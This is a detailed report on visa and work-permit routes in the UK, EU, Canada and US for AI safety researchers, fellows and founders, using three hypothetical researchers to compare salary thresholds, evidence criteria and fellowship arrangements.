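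The clearest offer so far comes with Sovereign AI, a £500 million state investment fund that opened on 16 April. Mondaq reports that each company the fund backs gets ten visas with the fees and health surcharge paid, decisions within one working day, and a Home Office contact who can deal with delays. That would save about £68,000 on ten five-year hires from abroad. The visas are the existing ones, with the same salary rules.

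The fund invests between £1 million and £10 million in exchange for shares. A charity has no shares to sell, so it can't take part, but a start-up that sells safety testing could. In the United States, by contrast, nonprofits have the advantage. For a charity, the £750 priority service is the practical way to get a licence quickly.

### The EU Blue Card

The EU Blue Card is a residence and work permit for highly qualified employees from outside the Union. The European Commission's *EU Blue Card* (2025) explains that 25 member states issue it, all except Denmark and Ireland. The current rules come from a 2021 directive, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)378* (2021) sets out. An applicant needs

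- a contract or binding job offer for at least six months of highly qualified work,
- a degree that took at least three years or, in some occupations, equivalent professional experience, and
- a salary at or above the national threshold, which each state sets at between 1.0 and 1.6 times its average gross salary.

States may set a lower salary threshold for shortage occupations and for people who graduated in the past three years. This lower threshold can't be less than 80% of the normal one or less than the national average salary.

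In information technology, three years of relevant experience within the past seven can replace the degree if the work was at a level comparable to university training. Under the previous directive, accepting experience was optional and only twelve states did so, according to EU Migration Law Blog's *The revised Blue Card Directive*. Accepting experience is still optional for other occupations, and the minimum is five years. An AI policy analyst without a degree therefore has a weaker claim than a programmer without one.

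National authorities have up to 90 days to decide. They may refuse if they conclude that someone already in the local workforce could fill the job, and they must refuse if the employer exists mainly to bring in foreigners. Under the second rule, they might question a new organisation whose only employee would be its foreign founder.

A Blue Card holder can change employer, but during the first twelve months the state may check whether the new job meets the conditions. After a year in one country, the holder can move to a second member state for another highly qualified job and apply for a new card there within a month of arriving. The new job must meet the second country's salary threshold, so a salary that qualifies in the Czech Republic may be too low in the Netherlands.

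### Germany, France, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic

Germany's salary threshold for an EU Blue Card in 2026 is €50,700 a year. *EU Blue Card*, a page on the government's Make it in Germany website, gives a lower figure of €45,934.20 for shortage occupations, people who graduated in the past three years, and IT specialists who qualify through experience. The shortage list includes science, mathematics and engineering graduates, so most technical safety researchers can use the lower figure. The Federal Employment Agency must also approve jobs that rely on it, as GTAI's *Residence Permit for Skilled Employees* notes. Cardholders who change jobs in the first year can start the new job with their existing card but must notify the local immigration office.

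A German nonprofit that pays less than €45,934.20 can try the national permit for skilled workers. Make it in Germany lists no minimum salary for applicants up to the age of 45. Pay and conditions must still be comparable with those of local employees, and the applicant normally needs a recognised qualification. A charity that pays everyone €42,000 might be able to hire a foreign graduate this way, but probably not a self-taught programmer.

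France issues the Blue Card as one of its "Talent" residence permits, which can last up to four years and don't require the employer to get a separate work authorisation. The Talent permit for qualified employees has a lower salary floor than the Blue Card. It covers people with a master's degree from a French university and people hired by companies that the state recognises as innovative. A nonprofit in Paris could use it more easily for recent graduates of French universities than for people it recruits from abroad.

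The Netherlands has a national scheme for highly skilled migrants that many employers prefer to the Blue Card. Applicants qualify by salary and normally don't need a degree, and the salary floor is lower for those under 30. The immigration service aims to decide within about two weeks. The employer first has to become a recognised sponsor, which costs thousands of euros, although small organisations pay less. A nonprofit that expects to hire only one foreigner might do better with the Blue Card, which doesn't require recognition.

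In the Czech Republic the main alternative is the employee card, which covers lower-paid jobs and jobs that don't need a degree. The employer usually has to report the vacancy to the labour office first and give local candidates a chance to apply. The government also limits the number of employee-card applications at some consulates, so the applicant's country of residence can matter.

Universities and research institutes in all four countries can also use the EU's separate permit for researchers, which rests on a hosting agreement.

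### Canada's Global Talent Stream

Canadian employers often need a Labour Market Impact Assessment, in which the government considers how hiring a foreigner would affect Canadian workers. This can take months. The Global Talent Stream is a faster version for technology jobs, and it doesn't require the employer to advertise the post first.

An employer goes through these steps.

1. It finds the right category. Category B covers a list of occupations that includes software engineers, data scientists, cybersecurity specialists and mathematicians. Category A is for other highly specialised posts, and needs a referral from an approved partner such as a regional development agency.
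2. It agrees a plan with the government to benefit the Canadian workforce. A category B employer must promise to invest in skills and training, plus at least two other benefits.
3. It applies online and pays C$1,000 for each post, which it can't recover from the worker. An employer in Quebec has to apply to the provincial immigration ministry at the same time.
4. After approval, the worker applies for a work permit, using the approval letter and the signed contract.

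The Government of Canada's *Hire a top foreign talent through the Global Talent Stream* lists targets of ten business days for the assessment and another ten for the permit. The government expects to meet each target 80% of the time. If delays at the two stages were unrelated, about 64% of applicants would get through both on time. The employer can normally ask for up to three years.

The promises in step 2 are binding. The Government of Canada's *Program requirements for the Global Talent Stream* explains that officials review progress every year and will generally refuse an employer's applications for the next two years if they decide it hasn't made a reasonable effort. An AI safety group could offer paid internships to Canadian students or have its foreign researchers mentor local staff, which many groups would like to do anyway. A group of four people may still find the paperwork a burden.

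Category A fits nonprofits badly because the approved partner has to confirm that the employer is an innovative company that can grow. The salary must be at least C$80,000 for the first two posts in a year and C$150,000 for any others. Policy researchers' occupation isn't on the category B list, so their employers may have to use the slower assessment or find a route that doesn't require an assessment.

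An organisation without its own legal identity may also have trouble. The rules, which the government updated on 18 September 2026, exclude staffing agencies and take into account who pays the worker, directs the work and can dismiss them. A new project whose fiscal sponsor runs only the payroll would have to explain which of them is the employer.

The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) announced faster entry for AI workers through the stream on 4 June. *Canada plans to fast-track work permits for AI professionals* (Minks, 2026) reports a goal of 20 days or less for the whole process. The two existing targets add up to 20 business days, and Mondaq's *Employer Options For Streamlined Immigration Paths For AI Professionals* gives the new goal in business days too. If the goal is in business days, the change would save software engineers little time. Adding occupations to the list could help more,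 but the September rules still contained only categories A and B.

### Limits, low salaries and the end of a job

| | UK Skilled Worker visa | EU Blue Card | Canada's Global Talent Stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual limit | None | States may set one | None in category B; usually two posts per employer in category A |
| Normal salary floor | £41,700 or the occupation's median, if higher | 1.0 to 1.6 times the national average (€50,700 in Germany) | Local median for the occupation, or the employer's usual pay if higher |
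| After the job ends | 60 days to find a sponsor or leave | At least 3 months of unemployment, or 6 after two years | May stay until the permit expires, but can't work elsewhere without new permission |

Canada limits some foreign workers to 10% of an employer's staff, but only in low-wage jobs, according to CityNews' *Ottawa extends employment periods for temporary foreign workers, changes other rules* (2026). A safety nonprofit in Montreal or Toronto could therefore fill most of its technical posts from abroad if it met the conditions for each one.

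Britain and Canada compare a worker's salary with pay in the same occupation, while the EU Blue Card threshold depends on average pay across the whole economy. Software engineers are well paid, so a nonprofit that offers them less than the median for their occupation will often fail the British and Canadian tests, even if the salary is comfortable by local standards. An engineer on a nonprofit salary can reach the Blue Card threshold more easily. Policy researchers gain less from this difference because their occupation pays less.

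The EU is also the most generous when a job ends. Under the directive, a state can't withdraw a Blue Card for unemployment alone until the holder has been out of work for more than three months in total, or six months if they have held a card for at least two years. That gives someone who resigns over a company's safety practices a reasonable chance of finding another job. In Britain they would have 60 days, and the next employer would need a sponsor licence and a new certificate of sponsorship for them.

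From 2027, the British government intends to allow its "highest-skilled" sponsored workers up to six months between jobs, depending on how long they held the previous one. Withers' *UK Budget 2026* (2026) suggests that "highest-skilled" may mean highest paid, in which case a researcher at a small charity could easily miss out.

In Canada, a worker who loses their job doesn't have to leave at once, so someone with two years left on a permit has time to look for another. But the permit only allows work for the old employer, which makes it difficult to pay rent in the meantime. The next employer normally needs its own assessment. A 2020 public policy lets some workers start a new job before officials make the final decision on the new permit.

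### Results for Asha and Clara

Asha qualifies in all three systems if the salary is high enough. In Britain her doctorate currently reduces the minimum salary to 80% of the going rate, and if her post counts as research, her employer pays no skills charge. If her doctorate is from outside Britain, she needs an official check that it is equivalent to a British one. In Germany she can use the €45,934.20 threshold. In Canada her post fits category B if it matches the description of a data scientist or software engineer. None of these permits has a separate limit for people born in India, and her papers make no difference to any of them.

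In Britain Clara doesn't need a degree, because the skill requirement applies to the job, but she must prove her English. Her work as an engineer isn't exempt from the skills charge, so a charity that hires her from Germany and covers her own costs would pay the full £10,329, or £9,718 if it already has a sponsor licence.

Canada also gives Clara a good chance without a degree. Software engineers and developers are on the category B list, which doesn't require them to have a degree. The officer deciding on her work permit has to believe that she can do the job, and her eight years of experience should be good evidence. If her employer can get a referral to category A, five years of specialised experience can replace an advanced degree.

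Clara has free movement, so she does not have to meet the Blue Card's experience requirement. A Brazilian or Indian engineer with the same record would meet it in Germany with a salary of €45,934.20 if at least three of the past seven years were in IT work at university level. An engineer without a degree whose experience falls short of the H-1B standard may therefore still be able to work in London, Berlin or Toronto.

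## Visas granted on a researcher's own record

Officials judge applications for an H-1B, a Skilled Worker visa or a Blue Card mainly by the occupation, salary and employer. Some other visas depend mainly on what the applicant has already achieved. These have no lottery and generally no salary floor, which helps nonprofits, but applicants have to prove their achievements, sometimes to officials who have never heard of AI safety.

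Visas granted on a researcher's own record overlap with those tied to a job. The American O-1A is for people with outstanding records, but an employer or agent must file the petition. Britain's Global Talent visa has a fast track for people who accept certain research posts, and on that track the post matters more than the record.

### The O-1A's eight criteria

The O-1A covers science, education, business and athletics. NAFSA's *8 CFR 214.2(o)* reproduces the federal regulation, which reserves the visa for "the small percentage who have arisen to the very top of the field". A Nobel Prize or similar award meets the initial evidence test by itself. Everyone else needs evidence for at least three of these eight criteria:

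1. nationally or internationally recognised prizes for excellence
2. membership of associations that require outstanding achievements
3. articles about the person and their work in professional publications or major media
4. judging the work of others in the field
5. original contributions of major significance
6. scholarly articles in professional journals or other major media
7. a critical or essential role at an organisation with a distinguished reputation
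8. a high salary, past or promised.

Where a criterion doesn't readily apply to someone's occupation, the employer may submit comparable evidence instead.

The O-1A has no annual limit, minimum salary or degree requirement, so it lets some researchers avoid the H-1B lottery. The disputed $100,000 payment also applies only to the H-1B. If a researcher at METR has an H-1B exempt from the annual limit and receives an offer from Anthropic, Anthropic can file an O-1A petition at any time of year.

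The petition must include the contract, a description of the work with its dates, and a written opinion from a peer group or an expert in the field. USCIS approves up to three years at first, then extensions of one year at a time with no fixed maximum, according to Stony Brook University's *O-1 Status*. Each approval covers one employer, so a researcher who takes a second job or changes employers needs a new petition. USCIS has also proposed to stop deferring to its earlier approvals when it considers extensions, according to Law360's *Feds Propose More Scrutiny For Visa Extension Petitions*, but the change is not in force.

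Artists from Abroad's *Filing Fees*, a guide for performers who use the same form, lists the government fee as $530 for nonprofits, $830 for employers with up to 25 full-time staff and $1,655 for others. Premium processing has cost another $2,965 since 1 March 2026, under the Federal Register's *Adjustment to Premium Processing Fees* (2026), so a nonprofit that uses it pays $3,495, plus legal fees that are often higher than that. Premium processing has the same 15-business-day deadline as for an H-1B, but USCIS can meet it by asking for more evidence, according to Clark Hill's *USCIS announces inflation-adjusted premium processing fee increase effective March 1, 2026*. Collecting the documents and letters beforehand can easily take longer than the review.

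### The final merits judgement

A petition that meets three criteria moves to a second stage, where an officer weighs the whole record and decides whether the person is at the top of the field. In *Your O-1 Petition Meets Three Criteria. That Is No Longer Enough*, the immigration lawyer Maggi describes recent cases in which USCIS accepted that someone met three, four or even five criteria but still refused the petition.

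In *Mukherji v. Miller*, on 28 January 2026, a federal court in Nebraska ruled against this second stage because USCIS had adopted it without the public consultation the law requires. The court ordered the agency to approve the petition of the journalist who had sued. USCIS appealed, then dropped the appeal on 10 June. The ruling helped only that journalist. No appeals court has decided the question, and officers still apply both stages.

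*USCIS Releases Third Quarter Approval Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (Espinoza Jaen, 2026) reports that 91.0% of petitions were approved in April to June 2026, down from 94.4% in the last three months of 2024. The approval rate for the EB-1A green card, which has the same legal standard, fell to 32.2%. Officers are also asking for more evidence more often. According to Maggi, they did so for 23.9% of petitions in early 2026, up from about 19% a year earlier.

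These rates cover more than scientists, because the O category also includes artists, film workers and the assistants who travel with performers, as Chowdhury (2026) explains in *Extraordinary ability or extraordinary marketing?*. The most recent separate figures for O-1A petitions, in USCIS's *STEM-Related Petition Trends*, show that the agency approved 92% of those it completed in fiscal 2023, and that just under half of the approvals were in science and technology. Employers and their lawyers file the petitions they expect to win, so a 91% approval rate doesn't mean that a typical researcher has a 91% chance of approval.

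Since 5 August 2026, USCIS's *Evidence, Requests for Evidence, and Notices of Intent to Deny* (2026) has allowed officers to refuse a petition that lacks required evidence without first asking for it. When they do ask, they no longer have to allow the full 12 weeks for a reply. Maggi also warns that letters from experts now carry less weight, but the policy's summary refers only to affidavits submitted in place of better evidence. A professor's letter explaining why a much-cited paper matters should therefore be safer than a letter that is the only evidence that the work matters.

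### Evidence in a young field

Much AI safety research comes out as preprints (papers posted online before peer review), blog posts, tests of AI models and free software, which often don't match the eight criteria well. On 8 January 2025, USCIS updated its guidance with examples of evidence for people in emerging technologies, including AI, according to Erickson Immigration Group's *USCIS Updates Policy Manual Guidance on O-1 Nonimmigrants of Extraordinary Ability*. The examples help, but the employer still has to connect each piece of work to a criterion, and the table suggests how to do so.

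| Work | Criterion it could support | Useful proof | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-conference paper | Scholarly articles | Proceedings, acceptance rate, citations | Thousands of other people have one |
| Preprint | Original contributions | Citations, replications, use by other groups | No peer review |
| Blog post | Original contributions | Citations in papers or company documents | Not a professional journal |
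| Model evaluation | Original contributions or critical role | A company's published report that describes using it | Details may be confidential |
| Open-source tool | Original contributions | Downloads, projects that depend on it | Hard to separate one contributor's part |

Independent evidence that others used the researcher's work is probably the most valuable kind. If an AI company states in a published safety report that it tested a new model with the researcher's evaluation, an officer can check that without understanding the method. Researchers who test unreleased models under confidentiality agreements have a harder time because they may be unable to show the best evidence of their importance.

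Someone who is outstanding in AI safety may be fairly ordinary among all machine-learning researchers, so a lawyer may want to define the field narrowly. Maggi recommends comparing the applicant with others at the same career stage and showing how few people in the field hold similar credentials. Showing this is hard in AI safety because nobody has a reliable headcount of the field. Selection rates for fellowships and grants are easier to document.

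### The three researchers under the O-1A

| Criterion | Asha | Bruno | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes | Only if a paper won a recognised award | No | Unlikely |
| Selective associations | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
| Articles about them | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
| Judging | Yes, if she has reviewed papers | Possible, if he has reviewed papers | Possible, for example at a software competition |
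| Original contributions | Possible, if others built on her papers | Unlikely | Possible, if many people use her software |
| Scholarly articles | Yes | Doubtful, with one workshop paper | No |
| Critical role | Possible | No | Possible, at a well-known former employer |
| High salary | Possible at an AI company | No | Possible at an AI company |

Asha can probably meet three criteria with her papers, her reviewing and either her salary or the influence of her work. The main risk is the final judgement, because five main-conference papers make a good record but many people finishing doctorates have similar ones. She needs evidence that her papers had unusual influence.

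Bruno has almost no chance at present. Clara's case depends on what she built during her eight years in industry. If she ran an important system at a famous company and other engineers use her software, those could meet two criteria, and a high salary could meet a third. A nonprofit's offer probably wouldn't be high enough. The O-1A has no salary floor, but low pay can still weaken a petition.

### The UK Global Talent visa

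The Global Talent visa gives holders much more freedom than the O-1A. Irwin Mitchell's *The UK's Global Talent route for researchers and academics* (2026) explains that they can work for any employer, be self-employed, run a company, and change jobs without telling the Home Office. Someone who resigns doesn't have to find a new sponsor. The employer needs no sponsor licence and pays no skills charge, but the applicant still pays the health surcharge.

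Apart from winners of certain major prizes, applicants first need an endorsement from an approved body. Researchers have four ways to get one.

- **Academic appointment.** The applicant has accepted a qualifying post at an approved university or research institute. In April 2026 the government widened this to all doctorate-level posts there that consist mainly of research or innovation, as Erickson Immigration Group's *UK Expands Global Talent Visa to More Companies* reports.
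- **Individual fellowship.** The applicant has held a listed fellowship in the past five years. The lists come from the national academies, so a summer on an AI safety training programme is unlikely to count.
- **Research grant.** A funder approved by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state research agency, has awarded a grant worth at least £30,000 over at least two years, and the application named the person or their post.
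- **Peer review.** Experts assess the applicant's record. The applicant needs a doctorate or equivalent research experience and a recommendation from an eminent person living in Britain. People early in their careers can apply for "exceptional promise" rather than "exceptional talent", which requires a second letter.

Under the grant option, the researcher must also spend at least half their time on the grant and have at least a year left on their contract or hosting agreement, according to the government's guide, *Work in the UK as a researcher or academic leader*. UKRI must have approved the organisation that employs or hosts them. On 6 August 2026 the government added more than 100 companies to the approved hosts, including AstraZeneca and Jaguar Land Rover. A grant from an unlisted foundation doesn't count, however large, so a safety charity should check the official lists of funders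 and hosts before it relies on this option.

Engineers can instead apply in the digital technology category, with an endorsement from Tech Nation, which supports British technology companies. Work on commercial products and contributions to the wider field count, as well as research. Applicants need three letters from well-established people and can submit only a limited number of documents, according to Irwin Mitchell's *The UK's Global Talent route for tech experts*.

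Asha's application would be easy if a British university offered her a doctorate-level research post, because nobody would need to judge her five papers. At a charity that UKRI hasn't approved, she would have to go through peer review, and the "exceptional promise" category would suit her record. Bruno fails all four research options because his stipend lasts only six months, he has no qualifying post or listed fellowship, and he is far from having the equivalent of a doctorate. Clara's best chance is the digital technology route. Her eight years of competent work won't be enough by themselves, since she has to show that people outside her company recognise it.

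### Refunds and the Global Talent Taskforce

The UK government has promised more on visa fee refunds than it has so far delivered to safety researchers. Times Higher Education's *UK to reimburse visa fees for AI and quantum researchers* (2026) reported the original promise on 20 January, and the AI minister repeated it in February and mentioned a dedicated AI stream. In July, Lewis Silkin's *Government unveils scale-up concierge service and immigration incentives* (2026) described an actual programme, the Visa Fees Reimbursement Scheme for Scale-Ups.

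The scheme is for growing businesses in clean energy, life sciences and technology. It has a limited budget and runs until 1 March 2027 unless the government extends it, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Immigration Update* (2026). A company that sells AI safety testing might benefit, but a charity, or a researcher who applies for Global Talent without an employer, probably wouldn't get a refund.

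The Global Talent Taskforce recruits leading researchers and founders to the UK and helps them with visas and the move. Ministers announced it on 22 June 2025, alongside a £54 million Global Talent Fund, according to DavidsonMorris' *New UK Global Talent Taskforce*. Mondaq calls it a "headhunting and concierge" unit and adds that its resources doubled in January 2026, with a new focus on AI. The taskforce doesn't issue visas or change who qualifies, and it is more likely to approach a well-known professor than a new graduate.

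### The High Potential Individual visa

The British High Potential Individual visa is for recent graduates and requires no job offer, endorsement or publications. It lasts two years, or three for someone with a doctorate, and the holder can't extend it.

Applicants must have received a degree within the past five years from a university that was on the Home Office's list for the year they received the degree. The list consists of universities outside Britain that do well in international rankings. On 4 November 2025 the government roughly doubled the number of universities on the list and capped applications at 8,000 a year.

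This is one of the simplest ways for a small charity to hire someone. The charity can offer a short contract at a modest salary without becoming a sponsor, and the graduate can switch to a Skilled Worker or Global Talent visa later. Asha qualifies if her doctorate is recent and from a listed university. Bruno doesn't qualify because his university is unranked. Clara would need a recent degree, which she probably doesn't have after eight years of work.

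### France and Canada

France offers a version of its Talent permit to people with a national or international reputation in fields that include scientific and intellectual work. Applicants must show that their reputation is established, or is likely to contribute significantly to France's economy or standing, and that they will have enough to live on. France has no equivalent of the eight American criteria, so officials have wide discretion and applicants can't easily predict the result.

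Asha could try it, but a French university or research institute would more naturally use the separate Talent permit for researchers. Bruno has no reputation to show yet, and Clara doesn't need a permit.

Canada has no temporary visa like the UK's Global Talent visa, which people can get on their record alone and use to work for anyone. The closest option is an exemption from the labour market assessment for workers who would bring Canada a significant benefit. Officers can consider publications, awards, judging of others' work and important past roles, much as they would for an O-1A. The worker needs a job offer and normally receives a permit tied to that employer. The exemption could help a well-published policy researcher whose occupation isn't on the Global Talent Stream's list. Asha has a reasonable case, Clara could use the Stream instead, and Bruno's single workshop paper would be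 poor evidence of significant benefit.

### Founders

US law doesn't let people file O-1A petitions for themselves, but a founder's own company can file one. Official guidance, quoted in a note from the American Immigration Lawyers Association, allows a separate legal entity owned by the worker, such as a corporation or limited liability company, to act as the petitioner. The founder still has to meet the same standard of achievement. The company has to submit their contract, or a summary of an oral agreement, and describe the work it needs done.

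An older guide, which a Spanish O-1 holder wrote on the blog Nintil in about 2022, also recommends that the company be able to show it can afford the salary, and that someone else, such as an independent board, be able to dismiss the founder. Such a board still seems sensible, since an officer may doubt a job in which the same person signs the contract for both sides. Nonprofits usually already have a board with that power. A project under a fiscal sponsor could ask the sponsor to file the petition.

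A founder who consults for several organisations could use an American agent instead. The regulation allows this for people who are traditionally self-employed or who take short jobs with many employers. The agent needs contracts with those employers and a full itinerary, so the founder can't arrive before finding clients.

Starting an organisation is much easier in Britain for anyone who qualifies for a Global Talent visa. The founder gets the visa in their own name and can set up a charity or company, or work alone. A High Potential Individual visa also permits self-employment, but the founder has only two or three years to find another way to stay. The Innovator Founder visa has no minimum investment, but an approved body must judge the business idea innovative and viable, so a grant-funded charity is a poor fit.

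France's Talent permit for project founders covers people who invest in a new business or have an innovative project that a public body recognises. Canada has an exemption for entrepreneurs whose business would bring significant benefit, and they usually have to own at least half of it. Neither was designed for charities, which have no owners and may never sell anything.

### Are these visas only for established researchers?

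Much of the evidence that officials accept comes from already working in the field. An eminent British referee is easier to find for a researcher in London than for one in Lagos, and a researcher may need the visa to take the critical role at a distinguished organisation that would count as evidence for it. Le360's *UK expands Global Talent visa* (2026) reports that African researchers remain underrepresented among Global Talent holders. Solicitors Journal reports that over 12,500 people from more than 130 countries have used the research routes, but these totals don't show how evenly the visas are spread across countries.

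Early-career guides say that many newcomers underestimate their chances. The Nintil guide describes its author's successful O-1 petition, which cited two master's degrees, a research grant, a few publications, two or three peer reviews, an early job at a start-up and evidence of high pay. The petition also included blog posts, but the applicant never learned whether USCIS accepted them. Interstride's *O-1A*, a guide for international students, argues that reviewing papers or judging a software competition can meet one criterion, and that achievements never expire.

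Some of this advice is too optimistic. Interstride lists the engineering association IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery as examples of selective membership, but ordinary membership of either doesn't require outstanding achievements. Interstride also claims that the O-1A is reasonably straightforward for many founders, but it concentrates on the three criteria and says little about the final judgement. Successful applicants write most of the encouraging accounts, and the Nintil petition dates from before officers became stricter. Johnson Myalil, an immigration lawyer whom Chowdhury interviewed, complains that social media posts make it look as though padding a CV is enough.

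The guides are still right that a newcomer can prepare. A researcher who wants an O-1A in two years can review for conferences, keep records of who uses their tools, and ask for letters while colleagues still remember the work. This plan is more realistic for someone like Asha than for Bruno, who would first need a longer research record, and perhaps a fellowship to build it.

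## Fellows, students, grantees and visitors without an employment contract

A fellowship could give Bruno the research record he lacks, but it often doesn't provide the employer and salary that a skilled-worker permit requires. Programmes handle this very differently.

### How four programmes handle visas

MATS says roughly 50% of its fellows are international. Its next cohort starts in Berkeley and London on 19 January 2027. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, foreign fellows can get J-1 exchange visas for Berkeley. But MATS doesn't offer visa support for London, so London is a fallback only for people who can arrange their own permission to be there. MATS tells fellows to treat the stipend as a private grant for independent research and an educational seminar programme.

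Anthropic's fellowship is stricter. For the cohorts due to start in May and July 2026, Anthropic required fellows to have full-time work authorisation in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, or to obtain it themselves, and to live in that country during the programme. It did not sponsor visas for fellows, although it does for permanent staff. More than 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer.

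A machine-learning researcher identified only as L asked for $4,000 to solve this problem through Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. Anthropic had offered L a fellowship with a stipend but couldn't sponsor a British visa because the fellowship didn't count as employment. The request included $2,150 for the health surcharge. That covers well over a year, so L was probably applying for a much longer visa than the fellowship needed, perhaps a youth-mobility visa, which doesn't require a sponsor.

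GovAI, which trains researchers in AI policy, sponsors short placements. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* offers a "salary" of £12,000 for three months in London, with a temporary work visa for those who need one. In the previous round, GovAI called the same sum a stipend and offered the same visa. So what the payment is called seems to matter less than whether the host has arranged a sponsor.

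Pivotal Research also runs a London fellowship, which it advertised in *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* with a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000. In an earlier visa guide, the programme told fellows to enter as visitors.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Help with visas |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | $1,600 a week | J-1 for Berkeley, none for London |
| Anthropic | 4 months | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week | No sponsorship |
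| GovAI | 3 months | £12,000 | Sponsors a British temporary work visa |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | £6,000–8,000 | Guidance on entering as a visitor |

For a 40-hour week, Pivotal's smallest stipend is about £16.70 an hour and GovAI's payment is £25. Both are above the British minimum wage of £12.71, so low pay isn't the main difficulty.

### The J-1 exchange visa

The J-1 visa lets foreigners take part in American exchange programmes, including research. It has no lottery, the host doesn't have to petition USCIS, and the disputed H-1B payment doesn't apply. The State Department approves the sponsors, which include universities, laboratories and some nonprofits. Once a sponsor accepts a visitor, it issues a form with the dates, category and source of funding. The visitor takes this form to a US consulate and must convince an officer that they intend to go home afterwards.

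Approved sponsors must have at least five exchange visitors a year, so a safety group that wants to host one foreigner usually needs a university, or a body that sponsors placements at other organisations, to issue the form.

Berkeley Lab's *J-1 Visa*, a guide from a US government laboratory, allows one month for the lab's paperwork and then a week to several months for the visa. MATS sends its offers in early to mid-November, nine to eleven weeks before the January start, which is enough time only if the consulate is fast. A fellow on a J-1 also can't take part in MATS part-time.

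Four J-1 categories could suit a safety fellowship.

- **Short-term scholar.** This covers stays of up to six months by professors, researchers and people with similar education or accomplishments.
- **Research scholar.** The stay can last from three weeks to five years.
- **Intern.** Students at foreign universities, and people who graduated from one in the past year, can come for up to 12 months.
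- **Trainee.** Someone with a foreign degree and a year's related experience abroad can come for up to 18 months.

The choice of category can cause problems later. About 80% of MATS fellows who apply for an extension get one. Extensions last six or twelve months, so a short-term scholar would reach the category's time limit before finishing. A research scholar could stay for the extension, but once that programme ends, they can't start another as a research scholar for 24 months, even if they have used only a few months of the five years allowed.

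After their exchange, some J-1 visitors must spend a total of two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card. The rule applies if their own government or the US government funded the exchange, or if the US lists their skills as ones their country needs. A private grant like MATS's doesn't trigger it. The State Department removed India and Brazil from the skills list in December 2024, so the rule now applies to far fewer safety researchers. People subject to it can ask for a waiver, or go abroad and apply for an O-1A.

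Exchange visitors and students in the US are normally allowed to stay for as long as their programme lasts. A US government rule published on 17 July 2026 would replace this with a fixed period of no more than four years, after which they would have to apply for an extension. University of Oregon's *FAQs for J-1 Scholars* gives 15 September 2026 as the start date, but a federal court in Massachusetts postponed the rule the day before, according to National Law Review's *Court Postpones DHS Fixed-Term Admission Rule for F, J, and I Nonimmigrants* (2026).

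The same court struck the rule down on 16 November. National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates Rule That Would Have Ended “Duration of Status”* (2026) reports that the department hadn't justified the costs or properly considered alternatives. The government may appeal, but an appeal alone wouldn't bring the rule back. The four-year limit would have made little difference to a three-month fellow, but it would have affected doctoral students, because many American doctorates take longer.

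### Work permission for students in the United States

Foreign students at American universities usually have an F-1 visa, which allows two kinds of practical training outside the university. This training is their easiest way into an American fellowship. In 2025 Anthropic sponsored no visas, but it accepted F-1 students who were eligible to do either kind of training full-time.

Universities authorise Curricular Practical Training (CPT), which is for work that forms part of a degree. The government began to question some CPT programmes in 2026. Nixon Peabody's *DHS signals heightened scrutiny of CPT programs* (2026) reports that officials have told universities that CPT can't be optional if the university has called it integral to the curriculum. A doctoral student who wants to spend a summer at METR out of interest may therefore have trouble unless the department requires such a placement.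 Twelve months of full-time CPT also makes the student ineligible for Optional Practical Training (OPT).

Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets a student work in their field for 12 months, usually after graduation. Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can add 24 months through the STEM extension. According to Higher Ed Dive's *DHS proposes $70K fee for initial OPT participation and $30K for extensions*, about 294,000 people took part in 2024–25, more than twice as many as a decade earlier.

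The first year of OPT suits fellowships because the graduate can be an employee, a contractor, self-employed or an unpaid volunteer, as long as they work at least 20 hours a week in their field. They can be without work for no more than 90 days. The two-year STEM extension is much less flexible because it requires a paid job, a formal training plan and an employer that uses the government's electronic system for checking work permission. Someone living on an independent grant can therefore use the first year but would normally need a job for the other two.

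These rules may change. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), a proposal published on 8 October, would charge $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later one. The university would pay before recommending the student, but could pass the cost on to students or employers, according to National Law Review's *DHS Proposes New OPT Fees* (2026). The public comment period ended on 9 November, and the fees aren't in force.

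The first fee alone would be more than the roughly $67,000 a fellow earns in four months at Anthropic. Students can also use some OPT before they graduate, for example for a summer fellowship. Under the proposed wording, that would cost $70,000, the remaining months after graduation $30,000, and the STEM extension $30,000, or $130,000 in all. Few universities would pay this for a student to spend the summer on AI safety.

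The department has warned that it may close OPT altogether without the fees. This threat is more serious than it would be for the H-1B because, as EIG Law's *DHS Confirms Review of OPT and STEM OPT* points out, OPT rests on regulations rather than an act of Congress. The government can change those regulations without new legislation, although it has to consult first. Nixon Peabody reports a separate proposal, still under White House review, to revise which employers are exempt from the H-1B lottery. Either change could affect graduates who plan to move from OPT to a research nonprofit.

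Other countries offer graduates of their own universities a similar period of work. Britain's Graduate visa lasts three years for people with a doctorate and two years for other graduates, though the two-year term will fall to 18 months for applications made from 1 January 2027. EU countries that apply the common rules must give graduates at least nine months to look for a job or start a business. Canada gives many graduates an open work permit for up to three years. None of these requires a sponsor, so graduates can usually take a fellowship without the programme having to arrange anything.

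### Britain's Government Authorised Exchange visa

The UK's Government Authorised Exchange visa is a temporary work visa for research, training and fellowships. An applicant needs a certificate of sponsorship from an approved exchange scheme, and a host can sponsor someone only if it belongs to a scheme. Free Movement's *Immigration Rules* (2026) lists 32 schemes. The schemes below are the most useful for AI safety.

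| Scheme | Possible hosts | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored Researchers | Universities | 24 months |
| Science, Research and Academia | Independent research organisations and public laboratories that UKRI approves | 24 months |
| Future Technology Research and Innovation | Approved organisations working on AI and four other technologies | 24 months for research, 12 for work experience |
| BUNAC and GTI internships | Many kinds of employer, for students and graduates | 12 months |

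The third scheme mentions AI, but a safety start-up may not qualify. UKRI's *Getting a temporary visa to do short term research in the UK* explains that a business must already have a top-rated Skilled Worker licence and have received money from Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. The second scheme would suit a charity funded by private donors better, but only if UKRI accepts the charity as an independent research organisation. UKRI's *Licensed sponsoring organisations for temporary work visa schemes* lists the Institute for Fiscal Studies and the Natural History Museum, both much older and larger than a typical safety charity.

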